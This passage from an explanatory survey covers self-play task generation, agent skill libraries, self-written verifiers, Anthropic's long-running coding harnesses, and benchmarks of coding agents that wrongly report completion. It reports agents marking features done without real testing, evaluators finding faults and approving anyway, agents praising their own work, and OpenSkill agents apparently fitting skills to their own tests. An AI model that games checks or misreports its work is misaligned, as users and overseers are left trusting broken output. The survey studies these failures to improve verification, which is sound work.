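A poor set of tasks isn't useful for training, even if every verdict is correct. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, argue that proposers tend to return to skills the solver has already mastered, so pass rates are high but the solver learns little. On open-ended tasks, they expect proposers to favour clean, familiar problems that resemble their original training data. In one experiment, two Qwen maths models trained on labels they had generated. Over three rounds, one model's average score rose from 37.1% to 40.3% and the other's from 45.3% to 50.6%. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse.

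A learnability reward counters part of this drift, since a task that the solver always completes gets no reward. It does not ensure variety, because a proposer can keep writing moderately hard problems of one kind. R-Zero therefore penalises similar questions, and the solver's maths score was about three points lower without the penalty. But the penalty compares wording within a batch, so it can miss a repeated idea that is worded differently or appears in a later batch.

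Human-written examples can make a model's self-set tasks more varied. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 queries under different conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, the most varied model scored 12.0, while prompting with a whole collection of human-written tasks raised the score to 29.1. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) applies a similar idea to R-Zero. The proposer is shown a few human-written examples, and the solver practises on medium-difficulty problems, both human-written and self-set.

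*MM-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for models that process images and text, was still improving in its fifth round, so an early decline is not inevitable.

Some self-set tasks are impossible or badly described. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) requires the proposer to carry out its own task before the solver gets it. The proposer explores an environment, such as a set of simulated phone apps, announces a task and completes it. It can mark subtasks along the way, and then writes the final description. The harness saves the state at each of these points and later compares the solver's changes with the proposer's.

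This guarantees that the final state is reachable, and the model does not have to write a test. A filter removes proposals that have no final description, repeat subtasks, or mention an app or object that the proposer never encountered. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, and the proposer also gets a bonus for each subtask and for using different kinds of action. To discourage padding, the subtask bonus excludes subtasks with the same effect and similar wording.

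On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in such apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way passed the benchmark's own tests on 59.7% of tasks. Training on human-written tasks gave 62.7%, and the Self-Challenging method gave about 52%.

As in Code-as-Task, the filter does not test the instruction, so the instruction may not match what the proposer did. Suppose the proposer adds a song to a playlist but writes an instruction to add the song and delete an old one. If both songs appeared while it was exploring, the instruction passes the filter. A solver that only adds the song then earns full marks, while one that also deletes the old song fails because its final state differs from the proposer's. Training would teach the solver to skip the deletion.

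## Skill libraries: what happens after a false success is stored

After a false completion, an agent's skill library may contain a skill that does not do what its description promises.

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that builds a skill library for each website it explores. GPT-4o looks at a page, proposes a skill that visitors might find useful, and tries to carry it out. A prompted model then judges from the action log and final screenshot whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, GPT-4o turns the attempt into a Python function. The harness tests the function on inputs that the model makes up and marks it as verified if it runs without an error.

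One of these functions was meant to change a product's stock quantity in an online shop. It failed because the buttons it needed were not on the page. GPT-4o changed the function to click a button only if it was there, and otherwise to print a message and stop, which left the cause unfixed. A missing button could no longer cause an error, and the function counted as verified even though it might leave the quantity unchanged.

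### How one bad skill spreads

When the agent next has to change a quantity, GPT-4o picks functions that look relevant. The prompt shows each function's name, inputs and description, but not its code. The quantity function's description includes a log of two successful updates and one timeout. The description also mentions checks for missing elements, but not that the function stops when a check fails. If that happens, the printed message is the agent's best clue that the quantity wasn't updated.

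Larger skills call smaller ones. On a car-sales site, one SkillWeaver function calls three others to close pop-ups, filter by make and model, and narrow the search by distance. It then tries to set a maximum price, but if it can't find the price menu, it prints a message and continues. A user with a $20,000 limit would see cars at any price.

A stored skill also counts as evidence that the agent can do the task. SkillWeaver gives the agent a list of the skills it has already proposed and an instruction to propose something new, so the agent is unlikely to try changing quantities again. Voyager's list of completed tasks has the same effect.

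A skill library is inflated if its size overstates what the agent can do. False completions inflate a library, as do duplicates and skills that worked once by luck.

SkillWeaver's libraries still helped overall. On WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites with its own tests, they raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.6% to 29.8%. On four real websites, where people judged the attempts, they raised it from 40.2% to 56.2%. Zheng and colleagues did not count the false skills or test a version without the check, so the libraries could have produced these gains even if many of their functions were broken.

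### How errors add up in larger skills

Suppose a share p of stored skills work, and a new skill needs n of them. If failures are independent and the new code adds no mistakes of its own, the new skill works with probability

pⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 5, this is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The last column of the table adds another level, where each of the five parts is built from five basic skills.

| Basic skills that work | Skill built from 5 | Skill built from 25 |
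| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 95% | 78% |
| 95% | 77% | 28% |
| 90% | 59% | 7% |
| 80% | 33% | 0.4% |

For 90% of the five-part skills to work, about 98% of the basic ones would have to.

This estimate is too pessimistic if the agent checks the larger skill before storing it. The check from the first section accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, so if 59% of five-part skills work, about 93% of those that pass the check will work. A failure can also prompt the agent to look for the bad part, although it doesn't show which of the five is faulty. Some parts also often don't affect the result, such as a function for closing pop-ups on a page that has none.

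But the second check may miss the fault for the same reason the first did. If it accepts half of the broken five-part skills, only 72% of the five-part skills stored will work. A SkillWeaver function that ignores a missing button will not cause an error when another function calls it, so a test that checks only for errors will pass both functions.

Errors also cluster in the harder skills, so the calculation overestimates how often ambitious skills work. Suppose a library has 80 easy skills, of which 78 work, and 20 hard ones, of which 12 work, so that 90% work overall. A skill built from five easy ones works about 88% of the time, but one built from five hard ones works about 8% of the time. An agent that keeps attempting harder tasks will increasingly depend on the hard skills.

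Functions that work separately can also fail when combined. SkillWeaver prompts GPT-4o to begin each function by opening a particular page. If a function that filters by distance did this, it could clear the make and model that an earlier function had selected.

### OpenSkill's tests against the real ones

Of the four systems discussed here, only SkillWeaver sets its own tasks. OpenSkill, CoEvoSkills and Skill-V write their own skills but get their tasks from benchmarks. Their mistakes are easier to measure because the benchmarks have tests that the agent did not write.

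*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that receives a task but no feedback from the real tests while it prepares. The agent first searches the web for background knowledge and plans one to four skills, each a package of instructions and scripts. It then searches again for facts that could expose a wrong answer, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or a published result for a known input. The harness removes the benchmark's name from every query so that the agent doesn't find the answers.

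The agent then writes the skills and uses them on the task. A separate session of the same model, called the virtual verifier, writes a test program. The verifier can see the task, the input and output files, and the facts from the second search, but not the agent's reasoning or code. If any test fails, the agent gets a report and can revise its skills, up to three times. It searches the web again if the problem seems to be missing knowledge.

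The same model writes the skills and the tests, so the virtual verifier is not an external check. But it uses facts from the web, which makes it more independent than a critic that relies only on information already in the model. For example, if the model gives the wrong size for a dataset, the official documentation can correct the error.

Yan and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with the real tests on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark for measuring how much skills help. They report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

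| | Passes the real tests | Fails the real tests | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual verifier accepts | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Virtual verifier rejects | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

The two disagreed on 33 tasks, with 25 false completions and 8 false rejections. The verifier's precision was 57%, while accepting every task would have given 49%. It accepted 80% of the successes but also 58% of the failures. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, works out to about 0.22, less than half Veritas's lowest score on other benchmarks.

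The 25 false completions varied in how wrong they were. Twelve passed most of the real tests, 81% on average, but SkillsBench gives credit only when all of them pass. Another 11 had output in the right form but partly wrong, such as a correctly formatted file with incorrect numbers, and passed 52% of the real tests on average. The last two, a search for similar chemicals and a code translation, passed none.

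A near miss might still make a useful skill if the next task doesn't depend on the incorrect part. A correctly formatted file with incorrect numbers is more dangerous in a library, because a later program can read it without any sign that the numbers are wrong.

Of the eight false rejections, three came from overly strict tests. In the other five, the verifier's testing process failed completely, mostly on unusual tasks such as security patches and mathematical proofs.

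The verifier looks much better by another measure. On a sample of 15 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that the verifier's tests addressed the purpose of 120 of the 135 real tests, or 89%. But each task has about nine real tests, and a skill must pass all of them. If each test has an independent 89% chance of being covered, the verifier would cover all nine on only about 35% of tasks. One of the verifier's tests can also have the right purpose but the wrong expected answer.

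OpenSkill uses each set of skills on the task it was written for, so these results show how often false completions would enter a library, but not what would happen next. If a library accepted skills at 57% precision and errors were independent, a new skill built from five of those skills would work about 6% of the time.

### Do self-written skills help at all?

On SkillsBench, Yan and colleagues found that skills a model wrote in one go, without testing them, slightly lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6, from 25.5% to 23.9%, but raised that of GPT-5.2 from 25.0% to 32.2%. With the full OpenSkill system, the models scored 43.6% and 42.1%, respectively. These scores come from the real tests, so the system was useful even though its own verdicts were unreliable.

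The researchers tested the parts of OpenSkill separately on SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, using Claude Opus 4.6:

| Skills available to the agent | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 81.6% |
| Written without web search or verifier | 74.5% |
| Written with web search only | 80.6% |
| Written with verifier only | 80.8% |
| Written with both | 82.7% |

Unchecked skills made the agent worse. The verifier recovered most of the loss, but the agent needed both the verifier and the web search to do better than it had with no skills, and then only by about one point.

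Allowing more than three rounds of revision lowered the score, from 82.7% with up to three rounds to 79.9% with up to five and 78.0% with up to ten, which is below the score without skills. Yan and colleagues suggest that the agent was fitting its skills to its own tests. If so, the agent gamed its tests without any change to the model's weights.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, report a larger effect from a similar verifier. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 85 SkillsBench tasks:

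| Condition | Pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| No skills | 30.6% |
| Skills written in one go | 32.0% |
| Background documents only | 42.4% |
| CoEvoSkills without its verifier | 41.1% |
| Full CoEvoSkills | 71.1% |

Removing the verifier from CoEvoSkills lowered the pass rate by 30 points, though the two middle results, 42.4% and 41.1%, come from single runs. The agent still had a better check than the verifier, because in both versions the harness can run the benchmark's real tests up to five times per task and tell the agent whether it passed. But the agent lost the verifier's explanation of what had gone wrong. With only a pass or a fail, it did no better than an agent that read the background documents and attempted the task directly.

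CoEvoSkills also uses the real tests to choose which version of a skill to keep, so an agent relying only on its own verdicts could not be expected to reach 71.1%.

In one example, the agent had to find a planet's orbital period from measurements of a star's brightness, correct to five decimal places. The verifier wrote 15 tests, which allowed an error of 1%. The agent passed all of them but only three of the four real tests, because its answer was not precise enough. The verifier then wrote stricter tests, and the agent passed all 20 but again failed a real one. In the next round, the verifier wrongly reported a failure because its own calculation gave 3.24158 days and the agent's gave 3.24156, although the agent had used the more accurate method.

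The published averages suggest that such false completions were common. CoEvoSkills runs the real tests only after the verifier's tests have all passed. This happened an average of 2.4 times per task, or about 204 times in total. Ten tasks never got a perfect score on the real tests, so the other 75 each did so once. That would mean the real tests confirmed only about 37% of the verifier's passes. Hard tasks pull this figure down because they go through more rounds.

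Even when skills pass the real tests, a library can look more reliable than it is. The 75 tasks are 88% of the total, but agents that later used the finished skills passed only 71.1% of the time. Some of the skills had probably passed by luck, which a single success can't rule out.

### Removing and revising stored skills

In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) says the simplest libraries, including Voyager's, add or refine skills but never remove them. Such libraries become harder to search as they grow. Li cites an experiment in which performance fell sharply once a library had more than about 64 to 128 skills.

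More elaborate systems merge duplicate skills, remove ones that don't help, or add new ones on trial. One called PSN undoes a change to its library if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. Removing skills an agent rarely uses is less reliable, because agents can use a skill often without benefiting from it.

Li also recommends recording why each skill entered the library. If Voyager's critic turned out to be wrong about rotten flesh, for example, the record would make it possible to find and retest every skill the critic had accepted on that evidence.

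*SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) focuses on correcting skills after the agent has stored them. Each skill has a purpose, a procedure and a set of conditions that a program can test. The conditions specify when the skill applies and what observable actions the agent should take when following it. The program uses only the task, the agent's actions and the environment's responses, so an action that the agent planned but never took doesn't count.

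After an attempt, the system compares the verdict from these conditions with the real outcome, which the environment supplies:

| Skill's conditions | Real outcome | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Met | Success | The conditions fit |
| Met | Failure | The conditions may be too lenient |
| Not met | Success | The conditions may be too strict |
| Not met | Failure | The conditions fit |

In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, one skill was for counting objects. Its conditions accepted an attempt in which the agent collected one object when the task required two. A language model proposed a revision that counted distinct objects. Another skill, for avoiding repeated searches, treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck. A successful attempt contained such a pair, so the revision raised the limit to three. This helped, but the skill's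 conditions still rejected two-thirds of the successful attempts used to test the revision.

Before accepting a revision, the system tests the old and new conditions on the same past attempts. The new conditions must not disagree with real outcomes more often than the old ones, reject a larger share of successes, or have lower balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures). The revision must also keep the skill's original purpose, because otherwise the model could remove a disagreement by turning the skill into a different one.

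Ma and colleagues trained a model alongside the library and compared several versions on ALFWorld. The percentages match counts out of 64, the size of their validation batch:

| Version | Success rate | Tasks out of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed library | 73.4% | 47 |
| Adds skills, never revises | 68.8% | 44 |
| Adds skills, revises after failures only | 67.2% | 43 |
| Revises without testing on past attempts | 75.0% | 48 |
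| Full Skill-V | 95.3% | 61 |

Adding skills without revising them gave a worse result than leaving the library alone, but by only three tasks. The full system's lead is much larger. Without the test on past attempts, the system accepted 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one of the three measures worse. The full system accepted ten, and none made any of these measures worse.

Skill-V's final library had about 200 entries. Skill1, another system that learns skills during training, filled its library to the limit of 5,000, about 25 times as many, and scored 97.5%, about two points higher. The entries may not be directly comparable, but performance clearly did not rise in proportion to library size.

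Skill-V cannot delete a skill. If a skill's basic strategy is wrong, the system can only narrow the conditions under which the agent uses it. The agent can also use new skills before they have any testable conditions. And since the real outcome is for a whole attempt, in which the agent may have used several skills, a failure does not show which skill caused it.

An agent that judges its own tasks would have a more basic problem with this method, because it has no independent outcome to compare with the conditions. Suppose a skill's conditions correctly require two objects, the agent collects one, and its critic accepts the result. The conditions then appear too strict, and the system may loosen them to match the critic's mistake. The test on past attempts would not prevent this if the critic had made the same mistake about those attempts.

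## Anthropic's coding harnesses: feature lists that agents tick off themselves

A large software project doesn't fit in a language model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at once, so a coding agent works on it in sessions. Each session starts with no memory of the last, so the agent needs a written record of what is finished. If the agent writes that record itself, any mistakes in it carry over to later sessions, much as a bad skill in a library carries over to later programs that use it.

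Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two harnesses for this kind of work. In both, a person gives a short request, and Claude expands it into a set of tasks and decides whether each one is complete. Because the person chooses the overall aim, these agents have less freedom than Voyager or LMA3.

### A list of 200 features

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) starts from an experiment in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop and asked it to build a clone of claude.ai, the company's chat website. The agent tended to attempt the whole site at once and often ran out of context halfway through, so the next session had to guess what the unfinished code was for. Later in a project, a new session would see that much of the site already worked and declare the job done.

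That could happen because the prompt "Build a clone of claude.ai" doesn't list what the clone must do, so an agent that finds a working chat page has no requirements to check it against.

In Anthropic's solution, the first session writes the list. This session, called the initializer, receives a special prompt and expands the request into a file of more than 200 features. It also writes a script that starts the application, creates a progress log and saves a first version of the project in git, a system that records changes to the code. Each later session receives a different prompt, for a "coding agent". It picks the most important unfinished feature, works only on that, saves the code and updates the log.

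The initializer and the coding agent have the same system prompt, tools and harness, and differ only in their first user prompt. The same model therefore writes the tasks, does the work and judges whether it is complete.

One entry on the list is for a "new chat" button that creates a fresh conversation. It gives five steps: open the main page, click the button, verify that a new conversation exists, check that the chat area shows its welcome screen, and verify that the conversation appears in the sidebar. The entry's last field, "passes", is initially set to false.

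Every feature starts out marked false, so a site with 40 working features is visibly unfinished while others are still false. This default also makes missed updates fairly harmless. If a session completes a feature but runs out of context before marking it, a later session will waste some time on it, but the feature won't go missing.

The list can't help with anything the initializer leaves out. If it has no entry for deleting a conversation, every feature could pass on a site where users can't delete one. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), who both work at Anthropic, describe the opposite problem in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. Initializers wrote hundreds of features, including design mistakes that later sessions then had to carry out.

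### Changing "false" to "true"

In the feature list, the coding agent may change only the "passes" field. Its prompt includes a strongly worded warning that removing or editing tests is unacceptable, because features could then be missing or broken without anyone noticing. Without these limits, an agent could finish sooner by deleting hard entries or rewriting the steps to describe what the site already does.

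Anthropic tried different formats for the list and settled on JSON because Claude was less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. JSON stores information in labelled fields, while Markdown is a format for ordinary notes. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that ticking off a feature in JSON means changing a single value, while a list written as prose is easier to reword.

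As Prabaker and Wilson point out, JSON does not itself prevent destructive edits. A harness could enforce the rule with a short program that compares the file before and after each session and rejects any change outside the "passes" field. That would protect the tasks, but the agent could still write "true" next to a feature that doesn't work. SourcePulse's *cwc-long-running-agents* describes a later Anthropic demonstration that addresses this more directly, with scripts that stop an agent from declaring success without observable evidence. The protection depends on what counts as evidence, since a screenshot can show the wrong thing.

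In the original experiments, Claude often marked features as complete without testing them properly. It ran unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, or sent requests to the server from the command line, but failed to notice that the feature didn't work from start to finish. For example, the server might create a conversation when it receives the right request, but the "new chat" button on the page never sends that request.

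Anthropic gave Claude Puppeteer, a tool that controls a web browser, and told it to test each feature as a human user would. Claude then found and fixed bugs that it could not see from the code. Anthropic calls the improvement dramatic but gives no numbers. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) lists what is missing, including how many features the agent completed and how the harness compared with simpler methods.

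Claude could not use the browser tool to see the alert boxes that a browser displays outside the page, and features that relied on those boxes tended to have more bugs. The agent could presumably program alert boxes as well as it could program buttons, but it had no way to find out when the alert boxes were broken.

As with Voyager's list of completed tasks, a feature wrongly marked as passing tends to stay that way, because each session chooses its work from the features that don't yet pass. As a partial safeguard, the agent opens the site, begins a chat, sends a message and checks that a reply arrives before starting anything new. This catches a site that no longer works at all but would miss a fault in, say, the sidebar.

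With a list this long, even rare mistakes matter. Suppose that 99% of the features marked as passing really work, and that the errors are independent. A finished list of 200 would contain two broken features on average, and the chance that all of them work would be

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

An agent can therefore be right about nearly every feature and still usually be wrong that the whole project is finished.

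### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

Anthropic left open whether a separate testing agent would do better. In March 2026 Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, in which one of its developers describes building such an agent. The developer had found that agents asked to assess their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with a verifiable result.

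The new harness has three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Anthropic prompts it to be ambitious but to leave out technical details, because an early technical mistake would carry over into everything built on it. A generator then writes the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.

The generator assesses its own work at the end of each sprint, but an evaluator agent decides whether the sprint passes. The evaluator uses Playwright, another browser tool, to click through the running application as a user would. It also tests the server and checks the state of the database. It then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any of these falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails, even if the others score well, and the generator receives a detailed account of what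 went wrong.

Before the generator writes any code for a sprint, it has to agree with the evaluator on a sprint contract, which defines what "done" will mean. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the evaluator objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. The planner's specification is deliberately general, so the contract has to turn an item such as "a level editor" into testable behaviours.

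LMA3 didn't settle what "waste food" meant until after the attempt. A sprint contract fixes the interpretation in advance, so the generator can't later redefine the task to count a half-working editor as complete.

If both instances of Claude misunderstand what the user wants, they can agree on a precise and thorough test of the wrong thing. The Code-as-Task harness tried out each test on right and wrong solutions, whereas Anthropic's harness relies on the evaluator to read the proposal critically.

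### One sentence, sixteen features

The developer compared the harness with a single agent, using Opus 4.5 for both. The one-sentence request was for a tool to make retro video games, with a level editor, a sprite editor for drawing characters and objects, behaviours for them, and a mode for playing the result.

The planner turned this sentence into 16 features over ten sprints. It added animation, sound, an AI assistant for designing levels and links for sharing finished games, none of which the user had mentioned. The contracts were detailed; the one for Sprint 3, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria.

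| | Single agent | Full harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Less than a twentieth of the harness run | About $200, over about six hours |
| Appearance | Plausible at first, with a cramped layout | More polished and consistent |
| Play mode | Characters appeared, but the keys did nothing | The player could move and jump |
| Some remaining faults | Nothing showed users that they had to create characters before filling a level | The same, plus a character that overlapped a platform and a wall too high to jump |

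The single agent had produced something that looked like a game maker but couldn't run a game. The connection between the characters and the part of the program that runs the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where. In the harness run, the evaluator found less central faults of the same kind, including a mistake in the delete key's logic and another in the order of the server's routes, the rules that match requests to code. Prabaker says the routing mistake had passed the unit tests.

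The difference in play mode is convincing because anyone can press an arrow key and see whether the character moves. The comparison is much weaker evidence of why the harness did better, because the harness run had a planner, a design guide, a stricter process and over 20 times the budget, as well as an evaluator. A single agent told to start a game and press some keys might have found the main fault for a few dollars more, but nobody reports trying that.

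The developer also describes only one run of each kind for this request, and knew which was which when judging the results. This matters little for the finding that a game ignored the keyboard, but quite a lot for claims about polish.

### Talking itself into approval

The evaluator needed a lot of work before it could do its job. In early runs, Anthropic's developer watched it find real faults, reason that they weren't a big deal, and approve the sprint. Prabaker and Wilson similarly describe early evaluators that found bugs and put them off instead of requiring a fix. The evaluator also tended to test superficially, so it missed subtler faults.

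These problems need different remedies. An evaluator that misses a fault needs to test more or see more, while one that finds a fault and excuses it needs a stricter rule for turning findings into a verdict. The excuses are also much easier for a developer to discover, because the evaluator writes them in its log. A fault that the evaluator never noticed isn't logged, so the developer would have to use the application to find it.

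The developer tuned the evaluator by reading its logs, finding where its judgement differed from their own, and rewriting its prompt to correct those differences. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable. The finished game maker still had small layout problems, awkward controls and bugs in deeply nested features that the evaluator had not tested thoroughly.

Using a separate agent did not by itself make the grading strict, because the evaluator was still a language model and tended to be generous towards work by language models. But the developer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. Prabaker compares this with food and painting, where people can recognise faults in work they couldn't have produced. He also suggests that an agent with a separate role can more easily reject a design that the generator has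 already put a lot of effort into.

A separate evaluator may help simply because a developer can make its prompt as harsh as necessary without changing how the generator writes code. A single agent's prompt has to make it confident when building and doubtful when checking, and a change that helps one can harm the other. Anthropic did not test these explanations separately.

"Reasonable" here means close to one person's opinion. The developer doesn't report how many faulty sprints the tuned evaluator accepted or how many good ones it rejected, so its rates of false completion and false rejection are unknown. The developer also doesn't mention testing the final prompt on a separate set of sprints. A prompt revised to fix particular disagreements may do less well on faults that didn't come up during tuning.

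In an earlier experiment with web pages, the developer gave both the generator and the evaluator four fixed criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality), and supplied scored examples so that the evaluator's scores would match the developer's judgement. The generator then revised each page five to 15 times. In one run, it discarded a polished landing page for a Dutch art museum on the tenth round and replaced it with a three-dimensional gallery, which the developer considered a creative leap.

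Scores generally rose before levelling off, and later pages were usually better, but the developer regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. Describing the best designs as "museum quality" in the criteria made the pages look more alike. The first drafts were better than pages made without the criteria even before the evaluator gave any feedback, so some of the improvement came from telling the generator what good design meant.

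### When the evaluator is worth its cost

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while the developer was trying to simplify the harness. The model could build for over two hours without losing track, so the developer removed the sprints and had the evaluator test the application after the build instead of at every stage. The evaluator was now an unnecessary expense for tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still found important faults when the task was near the limit of the model's ability.

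The check from the first section, which accepts 90% of real successes and 10% of failures, shows a similar pattern:

| Share of work that is correct before the check | Share of accepted work that is correct | Failures caught per 1,000 attempts | Good attempts rejected per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 450 | 50 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 45 | 95 |

If the generator succeeds half the time, this check catches nine failures for every good attempt it sends back. If the generator succeeds 95% of the time, the check sends back about two good attempts for every failure it catches. These figures are invented, and the real evaluator also explains what to fix, but they show how a useful evaluator can become a hindrance as the generator improves.

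The developer tested the simplified harness by asking it to build a browser-based digital audio workstation, a program for recording and mixing music. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The generator did some testing before handing over its work, but the evaluator found that the application looked better than it worked. Users couldn't drag sound clips along the timeline, and there were no panels for playing instruments and no graphical controls for effects, although the specification called for them.

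After another round of work, the record button still captured no sound from the microphone and only switched on and off. An agent that ticked off features by looking at the screen could easily have marked recording as complete.

The developer managed to compose a short piece in the finished program by giving instructions to its built-in AI agent. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could check that a drum track existed but not whether it sounded good. According to Prabaker, people who listened thought the music was poor.

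### Completion judges in current coding tools

Developers no longer have to build their own separate judge. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, normally stops when Claude decides that the work is done. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* documents a command, /goal, that gives this decision to another model. The user types a condition, for example that all the tests in a certain folder pass. Whenever Claude finishes a turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. This model classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible to meet, and gives a short reason. If the classification is "not yet met", Claude continues, with the reason as guidance.

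The small model can't run commands or open files, so it relies on what Claude has shown in the conversation. Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that Claude's output can demonstrate, and to say how Claude should prove they are met. A user who wants a firmer check can attach a script that runs each time Claude tries to stop. This comes much closer to an external check if Claude can't edit the script or the tests it uses.

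Anthropic also suggests limiting a run's length by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. A verdict of "met" may then mean only that 20 turns have passed.

For agents that run on Anthropic's own platform, a feature called outcomes distinguishes success from running out of attempts. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains that the user writes a rubric, and a grader with its own context window checks the finished files against each criterion. The agent gets the list of failures and tries again, for up to three rounds by default and 20 at most. If the work still falls short, the harness reports that the agent reached the limit and doesn't mark the result as satisfactory. Anthropic's *Outcomes* adds that the grader can't see the working agent's reasoning and so can't be swayed by it.

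In both tools the user sets the standard, whereas in the two harnesses Claude wrote it. But Anthropic suggests that users without a rubric show Claude an example of good work and have it draft one, so the distinction is not always clear in practice.

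## How often coding agents wrongly report completion

Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents treat work as complete when it isn't. People or benchmarks set the tasks, so the results don't cover how well agents choose goals. They do cover how well agents check their work, because the agents chose their own tests and decided when to stop, as Claude does when it ticks off a feature list.

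### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. The chains are based on the development histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A language model wrote each request from the tests that the project's developers had added at that point in the history. The agent does not see these tests.

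Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent doesn't remember earlier requests and works from the code it left behind. It can write and run its own tests, and it submits when it believes the request is complete. A grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the results, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass.

The main results are averages over the ten agents, and each percentage counts something different:

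| Result | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | Single requests that agents complete when the code they start from is correct |
| 51% | Attempts at a whole chain that end with code passing every hidden test |
| 53% | Correct verdicts when agents review finished code, half of which is wrong |
| 59% | Chains that pass at the end if the agent hears about each failed request and gets one chance to repair it |

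Cuadron and Gupta do not break down the 95%, but it fits their results on the developers' own code, where individual agents completed 93% to 97% of requests. For the 51% figure, individual results range from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Much of the gap between 95% and 51% is arithmetic. If an agent completes 95% of requests and its mistakes are independent, the chance of 20 in a row without a mistake is

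0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The agents did about this well, making no mistakes in just under 40% of chains. The 51% is higher because it also includes chains in which the agent made a mistake but fixed it by the end. A large drop would therefore occur even if earlier mistakes did not affect later work.

### How an undetected mistake spreads

A chain fails if even one mistake is left uncorrected, and agents seldom go back to fix mistakes. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain passed again later.

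An example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked GPT-5.6 to add three decorators, labels that a programmer puts above a function to turn it into a command. Each had to work alone, and GPT-5.6 got this right. Request 9 asked for a way to combine them. GPT-5.6 handled this request in a new conversation, where it searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. It concluded that there was none because the decorators were brand new. Its new version could combine the decorators, but two of them no longer worked alone. All 41 application tests that it ran passed, so it submitted the code. Two hidden tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

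In 44% of first failures, the agent broke something that already worked, usually a feature it had built itself earlier in the chain.

Mistakes also make later requests more likely to fail. This is hard to measure because the requests that follow a mistake may themselves be difficult. Cuadron and Gupta therefore tested three models on the same requests, starting from the developers' correct code. They counted only the tests for the new request, so an earlier failure could not count twice.

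| Model | Requests failed on the developers' code | The same requests failed after an undetected mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are clear. Poor code quality in general is unlikely to explain them, because when agents built on their own code after it had passed the hidden tests, they did nearly as well as on the developers' code, with an average difference of one percentage point.

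The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed their hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions, so a passing run provided almost no evidence that the submitted work was correct. Testing may still have helped earlier, by exposing mistakes that the agents fixed before submitting.

### Second opinions and outside messages

A developer might ask another agent to review each change. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with all ten models. Each reviewer could write and run tests, and judged 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct implementations of the same requests. On average, 53% of the verdicts were right, compared with 50% for guessing.

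Seven of the reviewers, including all the Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of other models'.

Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, accepting 92% of correct code and 77% of wrong code. If 91% of changes are correct before review, only about 92% of the changes it approves would be correct. However, the wrong code was a hard sample because each piece contained a mistake that its author had failed to notice. Agents may be better at finding ordinary bugs.

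Telling the agent that an external check had failed helped more. In this version, when the code for a request failed the hidden tests, the agent got the request again in a new conversation, with a message that verification had failed but no hint of what was wrong. It had one round to repair the code before the next request. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains ranging from one percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu AI. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working feature broke, by 3 to 9 points.

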